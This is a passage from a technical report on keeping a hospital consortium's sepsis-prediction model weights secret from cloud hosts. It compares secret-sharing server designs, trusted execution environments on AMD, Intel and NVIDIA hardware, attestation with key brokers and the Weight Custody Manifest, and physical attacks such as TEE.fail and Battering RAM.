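Each server adds up its own column and sends its total to the hospitals, which combine the two totals and start the next round. When training ends, the two servers already have shares of the finished model, but neither has a readable copy. The same companies could therefore run the paid service afterward, an arrangement that would not be safe with an ordinary aggregator. The hospitals would still have their own copies.

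### When one server misbehaves

All of these designs hide the parameters from any single server that follows the protocol. They differ in what happens if one doesn't:

| Design | Servers | Who could rebuild the model | If one server departs from the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureML | 2 | Both together | Wrong answers may go unnoticed |
| PrivEdge | 2 | Provider and regulator together | Wrong answers may go unnoticed |
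| SecureNN | 3 | Any two | Wrong answers may go unnoticed |
| ABY3, malicious version | 3 | Any two | The others detect it and stop |
| Falcon, malicious version | 3 | Any two | The others detect it and stop |

In the multiplication above, Server 1 could add 1 to its share of the product, and the clinic would get 36 instead of 35. With SecureML, nobody would notice, and its proof that the parameters stay hidden would no longer apply. Falcon's checks would catch the change, but a server that kept cheating could still shut the service down. Some four-server designs, such as Fantastic Four, finish the prediction correctly even if one server cheats.

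A system with more servers can tolerate more collusion, but it has more overhead. Seven servers can tolerate three colluding ones if they use Shamir's scheme, which hides a number by splitting it into shares that are points on a curve. The 2026 protocol with the one-round matrix multiplication packs several numbers into each share so that the servers send fewer messages. With two numbers per share, seven servers can tolerate only two colluding ones.

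### Whether the servers will stay apart

Shamsabadi and colleagues argue that cloud companies do not collude in practice because they have no incentive to cooperate and because costs, regulation or physical barriers hinder them. Like reputation, this is a good reason to trust two large companies with a modest model, especially since they would have to split the proceeds of a theft, but it gives little assurance against employees or intruders.

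Splitting the parameters between two machines at one cloud gives no protection against the host, because the same company controls both. It would still help against a thief who got hold of a single disk or backup, but the hospitals are trying to guard against the company and its technicians.

Using two clouds is much better. If an intruder has a 1% chance of copying data from either one in a given year, the chance of getting both shares is 1 in 10,000, provided the break-ins are independent. They may well not be, because both servers run the same secret-sharing program, and a flaw in it could expose both, much as the flaw in SGLang exposed requests at NEAR AI. The hospitals' own administrator may also have the passwords to both accounts. Or one host may rent its machines from the other, as Fireworks rented from another cloud company, in which case both shares would be on one company's machines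 even though the hospitals had two contracts.

A thief also doesn't have to steal both shares at once. A share that leaks this year is useful to anyone who obtains the other three years later. The hospitals can prevent this by refreshing the shares, for example by having the servers add a random 15 to Server 1's 40 and subtract it from Server 2's 64. The new shares, 55 and 49, still add up to 7, but a thief who combines the old 40 with the new 49 gets 89. This works only if the servers delete the old shares.

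If both clouds are in one jurisdiction, a court or government can order each to hand over its share, possibly in secret. Choosing data centres in different countries may not help, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 covers data that American providers control anywhere in the world. A government is unlikely to compete in sepsis prediction, so this risk matters more for a model with military or political value. Using providers from different legal systems would reduce the risk, but their servers may be further apart, which slows every round of messages.

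The user's computer is a poor choice for the other server. *SecureRouter* (2026) splits values between the user and the model provider, which works when the provider owns the model. But for the hospitals, giving each clinic a share of the sepsis model would be as risky as giving it the decryption key.

**The owner or a participant can run one server itself.** If Hospital C does so, the cloud has only half of each parameter, and the other half stays within the consortium. Hospital C might betray the others, but it already has a full copy of the model and could leak it without the cloud's help. This arrangement is the best of these for secrecy. It also lets the hospitals count every prediction, as keeping the decryption key would.

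The hospitals' reason for using the cloud is then much less clear. In the protocol of Shamsabadi and colleagues, each server computes two matrix products per layer where an unprotected model needs one. Hospital C would therefore need a more powerful machine than if it ran the whole service alone, and the service would stop whenever either server failed. The cloud would mainly help protect the clinics' privacy, since Hospital C would see only random-looking shares of the patient records, whereas it would see every record if it ran the service alone.

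It might be more useful for the hospitals to prepare triples overnight and for two unrelated clouds to answer the queries. Suppose the sepsis model has 40 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output. Each prediction then takes 6,720 multiplications, so 4,000 predictions a day take about 27 million. At eight bytes a number, the triples would come to 1.3 gigabytes a day, which an ordinary office computer could produce. The comparisons would need more material. The hospitals would not have to run an always-on service, but they would have to avoid seeing the servers' messages, because anyone who knew the triples could work out patients' data from them.

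### What it costs

For small models, the main burden is waiting for messages to pass between the servers. A logistic model with 40 inputs needs 40 multiplications, all in the same round, and each server sends the other 80 numbers, or 640 bytes. The clinic adds the two shares of the score and converts the sum into a probability. For the neural network with two hidden layers, suppose each layer of ReLUs takes ten rounds. The three matrix multiplications add one round each, for a total of 23. At 20 milliseconds per round trip between the clouds, a prediction takes about half a second, which is fast enough for a doctor.

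Transformers are far more expensive, and many of the fastest published results do not split the parameters among rented servers:

| System | Model | Time | Data between servers | Do rented servers share the parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puma | LLaMA-7B, one further token | 164 s | 2.1 GB | Yes, three |
| FuseFSS | BERT-base, 128 tokens | 1.15 s | 0.89 GB, plus 13.7 GB of keys | No, they are public |
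| FuseFSS | GPT-Neo, 128 tokens | 5.1 s | 3.9 GB, plus 65.7 GB of keys | No, they are public |
| SIGMA | 7 to 13 billion parameters, one pass | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys | No, the parties are owner and user |

*Puma* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that three servers can generate a token with LLaMA-7B in less than five minutes. Das and colleagues take a more exact figure, 164 seconds, from Puma's published measurements. This is the time to generate one more token after the model has processed the prompt, on a local network running at 20 gigabits per second. The system dates from 2023 and assumes that all three servers follow the protocol.

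FuseFSS is much faster, partly because it runs smaller models on GPUs and does much of the work in advance. It uses keys made of random material, which the servers can use only once. If the hospitals ran 4,000 predictions a day with BERT-base, somebody would have to generate and deliver about 55 terabytes of keys every day. Ma and colleagues treat the parameters as public by default. Their method also works with shared parameters, but the matrix multiplications would then need more resources than these figures reflect.

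Predictions also take longer when the servers are farther apart. Ma and colleagues estimate that the BERT-base prediction would take 3.4 seconds over a local network with a delay of half a millisecond, and 9.9 seconds over a slower connection with a delay of 4 milliseconds. The delay between two clouds in different countries could easily be longer than 4 milliseconds.

Protection against a misbehaving server need not make a system much slower. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Mosformer*, present a three-server system for transformers that is secure against a malicious server. They found that on BERT and GPT-2 it answered queries about as fast as leading systems that assume honest behaviour, or faster. Such systems are still rare. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume that everyone follows the protocol and only four do not. They also found just one pair of systems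 whose results were directly comparable, so small differences between published speeds are weak evidence that one system is faster than another.

If the hospitals built their service on LLaMA-7B and each prediction took one token, Puma would need 656,000 seconds to make a day's 4,000 predictions, not counting the time to read the records. Eight groups of three servers, working in parallel, could finish them within the day. The servers would exchange 8.4 terabytes a day. Clouds commonly charge about nine cents per gigabyte for data that leaves them, so this traffic alone could cost about $760 of the day's $4,000 in fees. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Das and colleagues project that each token would take 27 minutes and 21 gigabytes of traffic.

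## Running the model in memory the host cannot read

Homomorphic encryption and secret sharing are slow on large models because no machine ever computes on the actual values. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the host's processor computes on the actual values at nearly full speed, but the hardware stops the machine's operator from reading them. The hospitals then need to trust the company that designed the chip, but no longer the host's administrators or most of its software.

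### What the operator of an ordinary server can see

A rented server is usually a virtual machine, one of several that share a physical computer. The host runs them with a program called a hypervisor, which gives each one its memory and decides when it runs. The hypervisor can read and change all of that memory. Whenever it pauses a virtual machine, it can also read the processor's registers, which hold the numbers in use at that moment.

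According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), cloud providers respond with background checks, access audits and separate networks. These measures limit who can use the hypervisor but do not reduce what it can do.

### How AMD's processors lock out the hypervisor

AMD designed SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) to protect virtual machines from a hostile hypervisor. Each AMD chip contains a small, separate security processor with its own firmware. It generates a random key for every virtual machine, so even two machines that start from identical files get different keys. It passes each key directly to the memory controller, the circuit that moves data between the chip and the memory modules. The hypervisor cannot read the key, whatever its privileges.

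When the sepsis program stores the parameter 0.44, the memory controller encrypts it as it leaves the chip and decrypts it when the program reads it back. The controller uses a tag on each request to select the right machine's key. Inside the chip the parameter is readable, so the program calculates with it normally. The encryption also depends on the memory address, so 0.44 has different ciphertext at different addresses. A hypervisor that reads the machine's memory gets only ciphertext, and the hardware encrypts the registers before each pause.

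Encryption alone would not stop the host from tampering with the memory. Suppose the program counts each clinic's predictions to enforce a limit of 200 a day. In the morning, the host could copy the encrypted memory page that holds the count, then restore that copy in the evening. The page would decrypt correctly, the count would return to zero, and a clinic working with the host could collect another 200 answers for query extraction.

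SEV-SNP prevents this with a table that has one entry for every 4-kilobyte page of physical memory. The entry records which virtual machine owns the page, at which address that machine expects to find it, and whether the machine has accepted it. The hardware checks the entry whenever the machine uses its private memory:

- If the hypervisor tries to write the old count back into the page, the hardware blocks it, because the page belongs to the virtual machine.
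- If the hypervisor reassigns the page to get around this, the hardware clears the record of acceptance. The next time the program reads the count, it gets an error instead of a zero.
- If the hypervisor redirects the address to a different page, that page's entry shows the wrong address or no acceptance, which also causes an error.

The virtual machine must then stop, because accepting a new page at the same address would let the host make the swap. Each entry takes 16 bytes, so the table uses about 0.4% of memory. AMD's earlier versions, SEV and SEV-ES, lack these checks, so the hospitals should confirm that a host offering "SEV" means SEV-SNP.

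AMD does not guarantee availability. The host can pause the service, deny it memory or switch it off, so the hospitals need a second host if clinics depend on the predictions. Switching the machine off does not reveal the parameters.

The host can also see when the virtual machine runs and which memory pages it uses. An ordinary neural network uses all its parameters for every prediction, so these patterns should reveal more about its architecture than about its parameters. But *HyperTheft* (Yuanyuan Yuan and colleagues, 2024) showed that patterns in encrypted memory could be enough to infer a network's parameters. Current AMD processors can close this channel with ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from seeing even the encrypted data. The hospitals can set their virtual machine to require this feature.

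Everything inside the virtual machine can read the parameters, including its operating system. A flaw in any of that software is as dangerous as on any other server, as NEAR AI found when an intruder exploited its prediction software. Intel's older SGX technology protects a smaller area, called an enclave, which holds only part of a program. *HasTEE* (Sarkar, Krook and colleagues, 2023) ran programs in an enclave with a support layer of 57,000 lines of code, compared with 27.8 million for Linux. Less code means fewer places for a flaw, but programmers usually have to adapt their software to fit the enclave.

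Intel's counterpart to SEV-SNP is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which also encrypts a whole virtual machine and checks its memory for tampering. Either would be enough for the small sepsis network described earlier, which can run on the CPU alone because its roughly 6,850 parameters take 27 kilobytes.

### Extending the protection to the GPU

A larger model needs a GPU, and without further protection its parameters cross the link to the GPU in readable form. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that reconstructed models by recording this traffic.

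NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100. The mode works only with a protected virtual machine on the CPU. The GPU's driver runs inside the virtual machine and sets up secret keys with the GPU. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts each block of data and puts it in shared memory. The GPU fetches the block, checks that nobody has changed it and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.

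The parameters are unencrypted in that region because the GPU has to calculate with them. Gu and colleagues find that a firewall protects them there, although *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes them as encrypted there too. To test how much the firewall blocks, Gu and colleagues read the H100's entire control area, about 4.2 million locations, from the host. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the locations returned zero and 1,042 still returned a value. NVIDIA has not published what most of those 1,042 are for.

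Commands to the GPU also travel through an encrypted channel. Gu and colleagues found that the channel encrypted the contents of the commands but left many of the labels around them readable. The host could see when the driver issued commands and might be able to repeat or reorder some of them. It could also infer the size of large transfers from how long they took. None of this exposed any parameters, but the researchers could not inspect the closed software that handles most of the model's data, so they could only reason about how it ought to work.

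A very large model runs across several GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted and assigns all eight GPUs to one virtual machine. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts the links. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to a whole rack.

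### From the disk to the GPU

Suppose the hospitals build a bigger service on a language model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on one Blackwell B200 GPU. They travel like this:

1. The hospitals encrypt the file on their own computer and upload it. The host's disks and backups hold only ciphertext.
2. The host starts a protected virtual machine. Once the hospitals have verified it and released the key, the machine decrypts the file in its private memory.
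3. The driver encrypts the parameters again, block by block, with the keys it shares with the GPU, and puts them in the shared area.
4. The GPU decrypts them into its protected memory, where they stay while the service runs.
5. A clinic sends a patient's record over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine. The prediction goes back the same way, so the host sees neither.
6. When the service ends, the GPU erases its memory and the hardware destroys the temporary keys.

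Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers to the GPU at about 10 gigabytes per second. At that speed, step 4 takes

140 / 10 = 14 seconds,

compared with less than three seconds on an unprotected machine. Elsewhere in the same study they give a speed of 3.5 gigabytes per second, at which it would take 40 seconds. Unsuitable software can make loading far slower than either figure. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, needed 287 seconds to load a 59-gibibyte model with the default loader, and 8.4 seconds after they redesigned it. The default loader would take more than ten minutes for the hospitals' 140 gigabytes. This delay occurs only when the service starts, but it makes it harder to add machines quickly on a busy day.

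### How much speed the protection takes away

Asad and Grunseid ran each workload with and without protection on the same server, with the same GPUs and identical copies of the model. They changed only whether the virtual machine used TDX and whether the GPUs were in confidential mode, so any difference in speed should come from the protection.

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
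| One GPU, adapted software | Under 1% of throughput |
| Four GPUs, long answers | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| One GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | Each step takes 10–13% longer |

Protection hardly slows the calculation, but it does slow communication. Each command to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, which adds up when a program issues nearly two hundred for every token. In one test, a program that sent its commands individually took 2.4 times as long with protection on. When it recorded the commands in advance and sent them as a single command, it took only 4% longer with protection on.

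The losses of 30 to 40% occur because the GPU sits idle while the serving software copies back each finished token. Normally the software makes this copy while the GPU works on the next token, but in confidential mode it has to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid removed nearly all of the loss by moving the wait to a separate thread of the program. Standard versions of the software did not yet include this change.

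No such fix exists for the encrypted links between GPUs, which slow the model most when it reads its input. In training, where GPUs exchange data constantly, one low-precision run took 24% longer. The delay in reading the input hardly matters when the model writes a long answer, so the headline figure of 1 to 3% depends on long answers as well as adapted software. The hospitals' service would instead read a long patient record and return one number, so it should run on a single GPU if the model fits, because there would be no links to encrypt.

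Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company that benefits from reporting low overhead. They measured only how much overhead the protection adds, not whether it works. NVIDIA also reports minimal overhead on Blackwell, but it has a similar interest because it sells the GPUs.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), who work for Mozilla's advertising-technology company Anonym, provide a more independent check in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. On one H100, protection cut total output by 15% for a 7-billion-parameter model and about 17% for a 30-billion-parameter model. (They give 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower speed.) Users waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token. The study did not trace the cause, so the higher losses may come from the older GPU, the software or the workload.

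Yin and Wang work for Phala, another company in the business. In most of their tests at full load, the newer B300 lost 13 to 27% with default settings. In one test, protection reduced output from 4,522 to 3,550 tokens per second, and changing a single setting raised it to 4,104. That improvement supports Asad and Grunseid's view that software causes much of the loss, but the results with default settings show that customers shouldn't expect a loss of only 1 to 3% from a standard installation. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% extra capacity and then testing the actual workload, which seems sensible.

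If the hospitals pay $5,000 a month for a server that is always busy, making up for a 3% loss would cost them about $155 a month. A 17% loss would cost about $1,000, and a 39% loss about $3,200. Even a 39% loss is small next to the slowdown from the cryptographic methods. With secret sharing, Puma needed 164 seconds to produce one token from a 7-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues' protected H100 gave each user about 25 tokens per second from a model of the same size, which is roughly 4,000 times as fast.

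### Protecting the model during training

A TEE can also keep the parameters secret during training. Encryption before launch comes too late for that, because the company that ran the training already has a readable copy. If the aggregator runs inside a TEE, the hospitals can encrypt their updates so that only the protected program can read them. The program averages the updates and sends the result back encrypted. The cloud company never sees the parameters and could safely go on to host the paid service, as far as the TEE can be trusted. The hospitals would still have their own copies.

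Sarkar and colleagues also hide the model from the participants. HasTEE is their tool for writing enclave programs in Haskell, and one of their examples is a federated system in which a model owner wants to use hospitals' data without showing the hospitals the model. The server's enclave holds the readable parameters and the decryption key, hiding them from the cloud company. It sends out the parameters under homomorphic encryption, so each hospital can compute on them with its own readable records without seeing the parameters themselves. The encrypted results return to the enclave, which combines them and starts the next round.

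HasTEE also guards against programmers' mistakes. If a programmer writes code that would send the decryption key out of the enclave, the compiler rejects it, because the program defines no way to turn the key into a message. Sarkar and colleagues leave side channels out of scope. Their example is about 500 lines long and simulates three participants on one machine. It shows that the design is fairly simple to program, but gives little indication of how fast it would run with a real model.

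Participants can avoid the slow homomorphic step if they also train inside TEEs. NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for federated learning, FLARE, supports confidential virtual machines for both the aggregator and the participants, and one of the stated purposes is to protect the model. Hospital A could then train the model on its own computers without being able to copy it. However, it would have physical possession of those computers, and TEEs resist physical attacks less well than software attacks. Google's *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) instead uses TEEs to control what a server can do with data from people's phones. A product described as "confidential federated learning" may therefore protect the participants' data without protecting the model.

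### Hosts without protected GPUs

Many hosts have CPUs with a TEE but only ordinary GPUs. A model that is too slow on the CPU alone can run partly in the TEE and partly on the GPU, whose memory the host can read. The protection this gives depends on what the TEE disguises before it sends work to the GPU.

The three-input model from earlier, with weights 2, −1 and 3 and inputs 4, 5 and 1, shows the difference. Its score is 6. *Slalom*, which Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh presented in 2019, disguises the inputs with random masks, much as Talaria does. The TEE adds random numbers, say 10, 20 and 30, and sends the GPU 14, 25 and 31. The GPU returns

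(2 × 14) + (−1 × 25) + (3 × 31) = 96.

The TEE has already computed that the random numbers contribute 90, so it subtracts 90 and gets 6. As with Talaria, the GPU needs the weights in readable form, so the host can still copy them. Slalom also checks the GPU's answers with a quick random test, which catches a host that returns false results.

*SOTER* (2022), by Tianxiang Shen and colleagues, disguises parameters instead. It keeps some layers in the TEE and multiplies the parameters of others by secret factors before sending them to the GPU. With a factor of 7, the weights become 14, −7 and 21. The GPU returns

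(14 × 4) + (−7 × 5) + (21 × 1) = 42,

and the TEE divides by 7 to get 6. The host has not seen the true weights. It can still see that the first is minus two times the second, because a common factor leaves the proportions unchanged. This is a much weaker guarantee than encryption or secret sharing gives.

The disguise is even weaker if the owner started from a public model, as many do because fine-tuning one is far cheaper than training a model from scratch. Fine-tuning usually changes each parameter only slightly, so a host that downloads the same public model already knows roughly what the hidden parameters are. Comparing the public parameters with the disguised ones can reveal how they were disguised. Even if it doesn't, the host can substitute the public model's layers for those inside the TEE and train the combined model until it behaves like the original.

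In *No Privacy Left Outside* (2024), Ziqi Zhang and colleagues tested existing ways of dividing a model between a TEE and a GPU, including SOTER's, and found that they leaked considerably more than running the whole model in the TEE. The usual approach is to train the model first and then decide which parts look sensitive, but fine-tuning spreads private information through all the layers.

The paper's alternative, TEESlice, separates the public and private parts of the model before training. It leaves the public model unchanged and puts everything learned from private data into small additional pieces. The GPU runs the public model, which is not secret, and the private pieces stay in the TEE. In the paper's tests, this leaked no more than putting the whole model in the TEE, with no loss of accuracy and less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier ways of dividing a model.

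The hospitals could use this approach if they built their service on a public language model and agreed before training to keep its parameters fixed. The federation would train only the added pieces, which would also reduce the data the hospitals send each round. The approach would not help with a model they had already fully fine-tuned or one they had trained from scratch. For such a model, they would have to find a host with protected GPUs or accept the slower speed of a CPU.

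## Releasing the key only to a verified machine

Protected memory helps the hospitals only if they can tell it is switched on. The host starts the virtual machine, so it could start an ordinary one, describe it as protected and copy the parameters once the hospitals sent the decryption key. The hospitals cannot inspect the server in person, but attestation lets them check it remotely. The processor signs a report on the software it has loaded and the mode it is running in, and the hospitals release the key only if the report meets their conditions.

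### From the upload to the key

Attestation combines a hash with a digital signature. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same code. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute but anyone can check with the matching public key. A protected machine's *measurement* is the hash of the software it starts with, and the private key belongs to its chip. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD processors derive this key from fuses set during manufacturing, and AMD's certificates confirm that it belongs to a genuine AMD chip.

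The hospitals also need a key broker, a program that holds the decryption key K and decides when to release it. The exchange goes like this:

1. The hospitals build the complete virtual machine, including its operating system and the prediction program, and note its measurement. They encrypt the parameters with K and upload the machine and the encrypted file. K stays with the broker.
2. The host starts the machine. The processor computes the measurement, m, as it loads the software.
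3. The machine creates a pair of transport keys for this launch only. The private one never leaves protected memory. The machine then asks the broker for a challenge, and the broker sends a random number, c, that is valid once.
4. The processor signs a report that contains m, the firmware version v, the debug setting d, and a hash of the challenge together with the public transport key, pk:

$$\text{report} = \text{Sign}_{\text{chip}}\big(m,\ v,\ d,\ H(c, pk)\big)$$

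5. The broker checks the signature, the vendor's certificates and each item in the report.
6. If everything is in order, the broker encrypts K with pk and sends it. Only the machine that holds the private transport key can decrypt K, and with it the parameters.

A larger model also needs a report from the GPU, which has its own signing key. In a draft from the American research organisation MITRE, *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) recommend computing the GPU's challenge from the same c and pk, so that the broker can confirm that both reports belong to the same launch. A server with eight GPUs must supply eight GPU reports, and the whole machine fails if any one report fails.

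*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) joins the two reports differently. The protected machine collects the GPU's signed statement and includes it in the data that the Intel processor signs, so a single report covers both chips. The system also signs statements about a model's activity, such as a fine-tuning run. It added less than 11% to the running time of common operations.

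The measurement covers the software but need not cover the parameters. Spina and colleagues note that a model file can exceed 100 gigabytes, which takes too long to hash at every start. They instead use authenticated encryption, in which decryption fails if anyone has altered the file. The host therefore cannot swap the hospitals' parameters for others undetected.

The same exchange works during training. If the aggregator runs in protected memory, each hospital can check its report before sending an update.

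### What each check prevents

The signature alone shows only that some chip signed some report. Each of the other checks prevents a different failure:

| Check | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Vendor's certificates | A program on an ordinary computer could invent a report |
| Revocation list | A chip whose signing key has leaked would still pass, even after the vendor had found out |
| Challenge | The host could resend an old report from a machine that somebody has since broken into |
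| Measurement | A genuine protected machine could run the host's own program, which would save the parameters to disk |
| Firmware version | The host could go back to an old version with a known flaw |
| Debug setting | The host could start the machine in a mode that lets developers read its memory |
| Transport key | The host could pass on another machine's report and receive K itself |
| GPU's report | The parameters could go to a GPU with its protection switched off |

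The transport key prevents the host from using one machine's report to obtain K on another. Suppose the host has a protected machine with the approved software and an ordinary machine. The ordinary machine requests K and sends the protected machine's report as its own. If the report contained only the challenge, the broker would accept it and send K to the ordinary machine. But the report also contains the hash of the protected machine's public transport key. The broker encrypts K with that key, so the ordinary machine cannot decrypt it.

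The link between the CPU's report and the GPU's report prevents a similar trick. Without this link, the host could pair a valid report from the right CPU with one from a protected GPU in another server, while the machine that received K used an unprotected GPU.

All these checks depend on the list of measurements the broker accepts. Anyone who can add to that list can approve a program that exports the parameters, and that program will then pass every check. Spina and colleagues consider an insider with valid permission to deploy software who inserts a compromised version. In their framework, the platform's vendor fixes the expected measurements of the operating system and monitoring tools, and customers cannot override them. These fixed measurements do not cover the prediction program, which the hospitals write themselves.

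The hospitals could protect themselves from one another's mistakes by splitting K into secret shares, one for each hospital. Each hospital would run its own broker, check the report against its own list and release its own share. A thief who broke into one broker, or persuaded one hospital to approve a bad program, would get only a random-looking number. Splitting K takes far less work than splitting the model itself, because K is a few dozen bytes long and the machine needs it only at startup. But no new machine could start while any of the three brokers was down.

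### Where the checking takes place

NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*, part of a 2026 design for running proprietary models on other people's machines, separates the verifier, which evaluates the reports, from the broker, which releases the key. One company could run both, but the host should run neither. Cloud companies commonly offer both as services, and if the hospitals stored K in the host's key service, they would be relying on the host not to release the key to itself.

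Spina and colleagues classify evidence by whom the recipient must trust. With silicon-rooted evidence, the recipient checks the chip's signature directly against the manufacturer's certificates. With provider-mediated evidence, the cloud company does part of the checking and returns a signed token to confirm that the chip's report was valid. The evidence can also pass through an online service run by the chip's manufacturer. Spina and colleagues do not rank these kinds of evidence, because a customer that already trusts its cloud company loses little by letting it check. The hospitals suspect the cloud company, so they should refuse its tokens.

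The language-model company Cohere has deployed a system that comes close to what they need. Its software runs on the customer's own computer and checks the AMD processor's evidence against AMD's certificates, without relying on the cloud. It uses NVIDIA's online service to check the GPU's evidence. This adds little risk, since a customer who uses an NVIDIA GPU already has to trust NVIDIA. However, a new machine may be unable to start if the service is down.

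Running their own broker also gives the hospitals a log that they control, unlike the host's logs. NVIDIA's design records each decision to release or refuse a key, along with the key's identity and the policy version. The log would show every machine that ever received K.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

The hospitals could write all these conditions into their own software, but a common format would let different brokers and hosts work together. OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released one called the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a developer preview consisting of a specification, a Python software kit and 91 public test cases. OPAQUE designed it for AI companies whose customers want to run a model on their own infrastructure. Like the hospitals, those companies don't control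 the machine that runs their model.

*Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an Agentic AI Foundation article by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, describes the manifest, a file that accompanies the encrypted model. The manifest identifies the parameters and lists both the measurements of the software that may decrypt them and the hardware evidence the key broker must require. The model's builder and a "custodian", which runs the broker, both sign it. The broker also keeps its own record of the correct manifest, because otherwise a thief could write a more lenient one and sign it with his own keys.

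The hospitals would be the builder. They should also be the custodian, or choose an independent company for that role, because a host that ran the broker would have K.

Permission to use the key expires unless the protected machine renews it at set intervals. Once it expires, the machine must stop making predictions and wipe the key. The hospitals could use this to end the service when the contract ends, without relying on the host to delete anything. This works only if the approved software is still in control, because an intruder who had taken over the prediction program would keep it running after permission expired.

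According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it ran the key-release exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration runs the broker and the workload as one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence instead of a chip's report and a placeholder key. When Siddique ran it, the broker released the key for an approved measurement and refused when he supplied a different one.

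The 91 tests are similar. They come in four levels, with 32, 37, 12 and 10 cases, and cover the manifest's signatures, the release of keys, custody while the model runs, and models derived from the original. OPAQUE's own software passes all of them. But the tests use made-up certificates and leave out the cryptographic checking of GPU evidence, and Siddique calls the result a self-test, not an independent certification. The tests are good evidence that the software makes the right decision for a given report, but they don't check any particular server, so the hospitals would have to repeat the exchange on the host's machines before uploading anything valuable.

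### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves only that someone used a signing key certified by the chip's vendor to sign the measurement and settings in the report after the broker issued its challenge. If the signing key has never left the chip, then a genuine chip loaded exactly the software the hospitals approved. The report does not prove three other things that the hospitals would like to know.

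**Attestation does not show whether the software is safe.** Asad and colleagues describe the measurement as "identity, not behavior". A server running the version of SGLang that an intruder exploited at NEAR AI would have produced a valid report, because the flaw was part of the approved program. Siddique gives the example of an approved application that has a function for exporting the parameters and still has it after attestation.

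The hospitals can check the program they wrote, but the host may have added software of its own. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Proof of Cloud* that some clouds run an extra layer of software, a paravisor, inside the protected machine. To learn what code the paravisor's measurement represents, the hospitals need the source code so they can build the paravisor themselves and compare the results. Microsoft's cloud used a closed-source paravisor before it introduced an open-source one, OpenHCL. A closed-source paravisor is a serious weakness for an owner who suspects the host, because host code that the owner can't inspect then runs where it can read the parameters.

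A measurement taken at the start also misses what the machine loads later. Spina and colleagues want the machine to check itself repeatedly, every 60 seconds by default, for altered parts of the operating system, unexpected programs and unexpected connections. If a check fails, the owner can cut off access to the key. By then the machine has already decrypted the parameters, so stopping the theft depends on how long they take to copy. Copying the 27-kilobyte sepsis network could take a fraction of a second. Copying the larger language model's 140 gigabytes would take almost two minutes at 10 gigabits per second, so a check every minute might interrupt the theft. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring will miss an intruder who stays within the program's normal behaviour. Leaving an intruder as little as possible to exploit is probably more useful. NVIDIA's design has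 a locked-down operating system, blocks the ports for remote administration and accepts only prediction requests from approved callers.

The attestation report identifies the chip but not its location. A host that promised a guarded data centre in Frankfurt could run the approved software on a genuine chip in an unguarded building elsewhere, and the report would still be valid.

The signature on a report cannot show whether the signing key has leaked, because a signature made with a stolen key is identical to one made by the chip, as Pogorelec notes. A revocation list helps only after the vendor learns of the theft. The risk of a leaked key also makes the location more important. A thief with a signing key from any suitable chip could forge a report of approved software that never ran, and the broker would then encrypt K for the thief. A host that did this would not have to touch the server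 running the hospitals' service, because it already has the encrypted parameter file.

### Trusting the keeper of the machine

A cloud company normally both runs the software on its servers and maintains the hardware. Asad and colleagues state that AMD's design is meant to protect against a company that misuses its control of the software, but assumes that the company won't physically attack the chips. Intel's design makes the same assumption. This is the main weakness of protected memory for the hospitals, which want protection from the company as a whole.

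Researchers have shown that the assumption is necessary. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that TEE.fail, an attack disclosed in 2025 by researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech, used physical access to extract keys from current Intel and AMD protected machines. These included signing keys whose theft also undermines attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs. KU Leuven announced, also in 2025, that Battering RAM, an attack it developed with the University of Birmingham, had extracted protected data from both Intel and AMD servers with limited physical access. Asad and colleagues write that researchers recovered the root secret behind the signing key on first-generation SEV-SNP chips, which allowed them to forge reports for those chips.

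The equipment cost less than $1,000 for TEE.fail and less than 50 euros for Battering RAM. Both sums are negligible compared with a model worth $2 million to a thief. Developing the attacks required expert researchers, but the main obstacle to using them is physical access to the machine, which the host already has. KU Leuven says that Battering RAM leaves no trace and that data-centre maintenance staff are one possible route for an attack.

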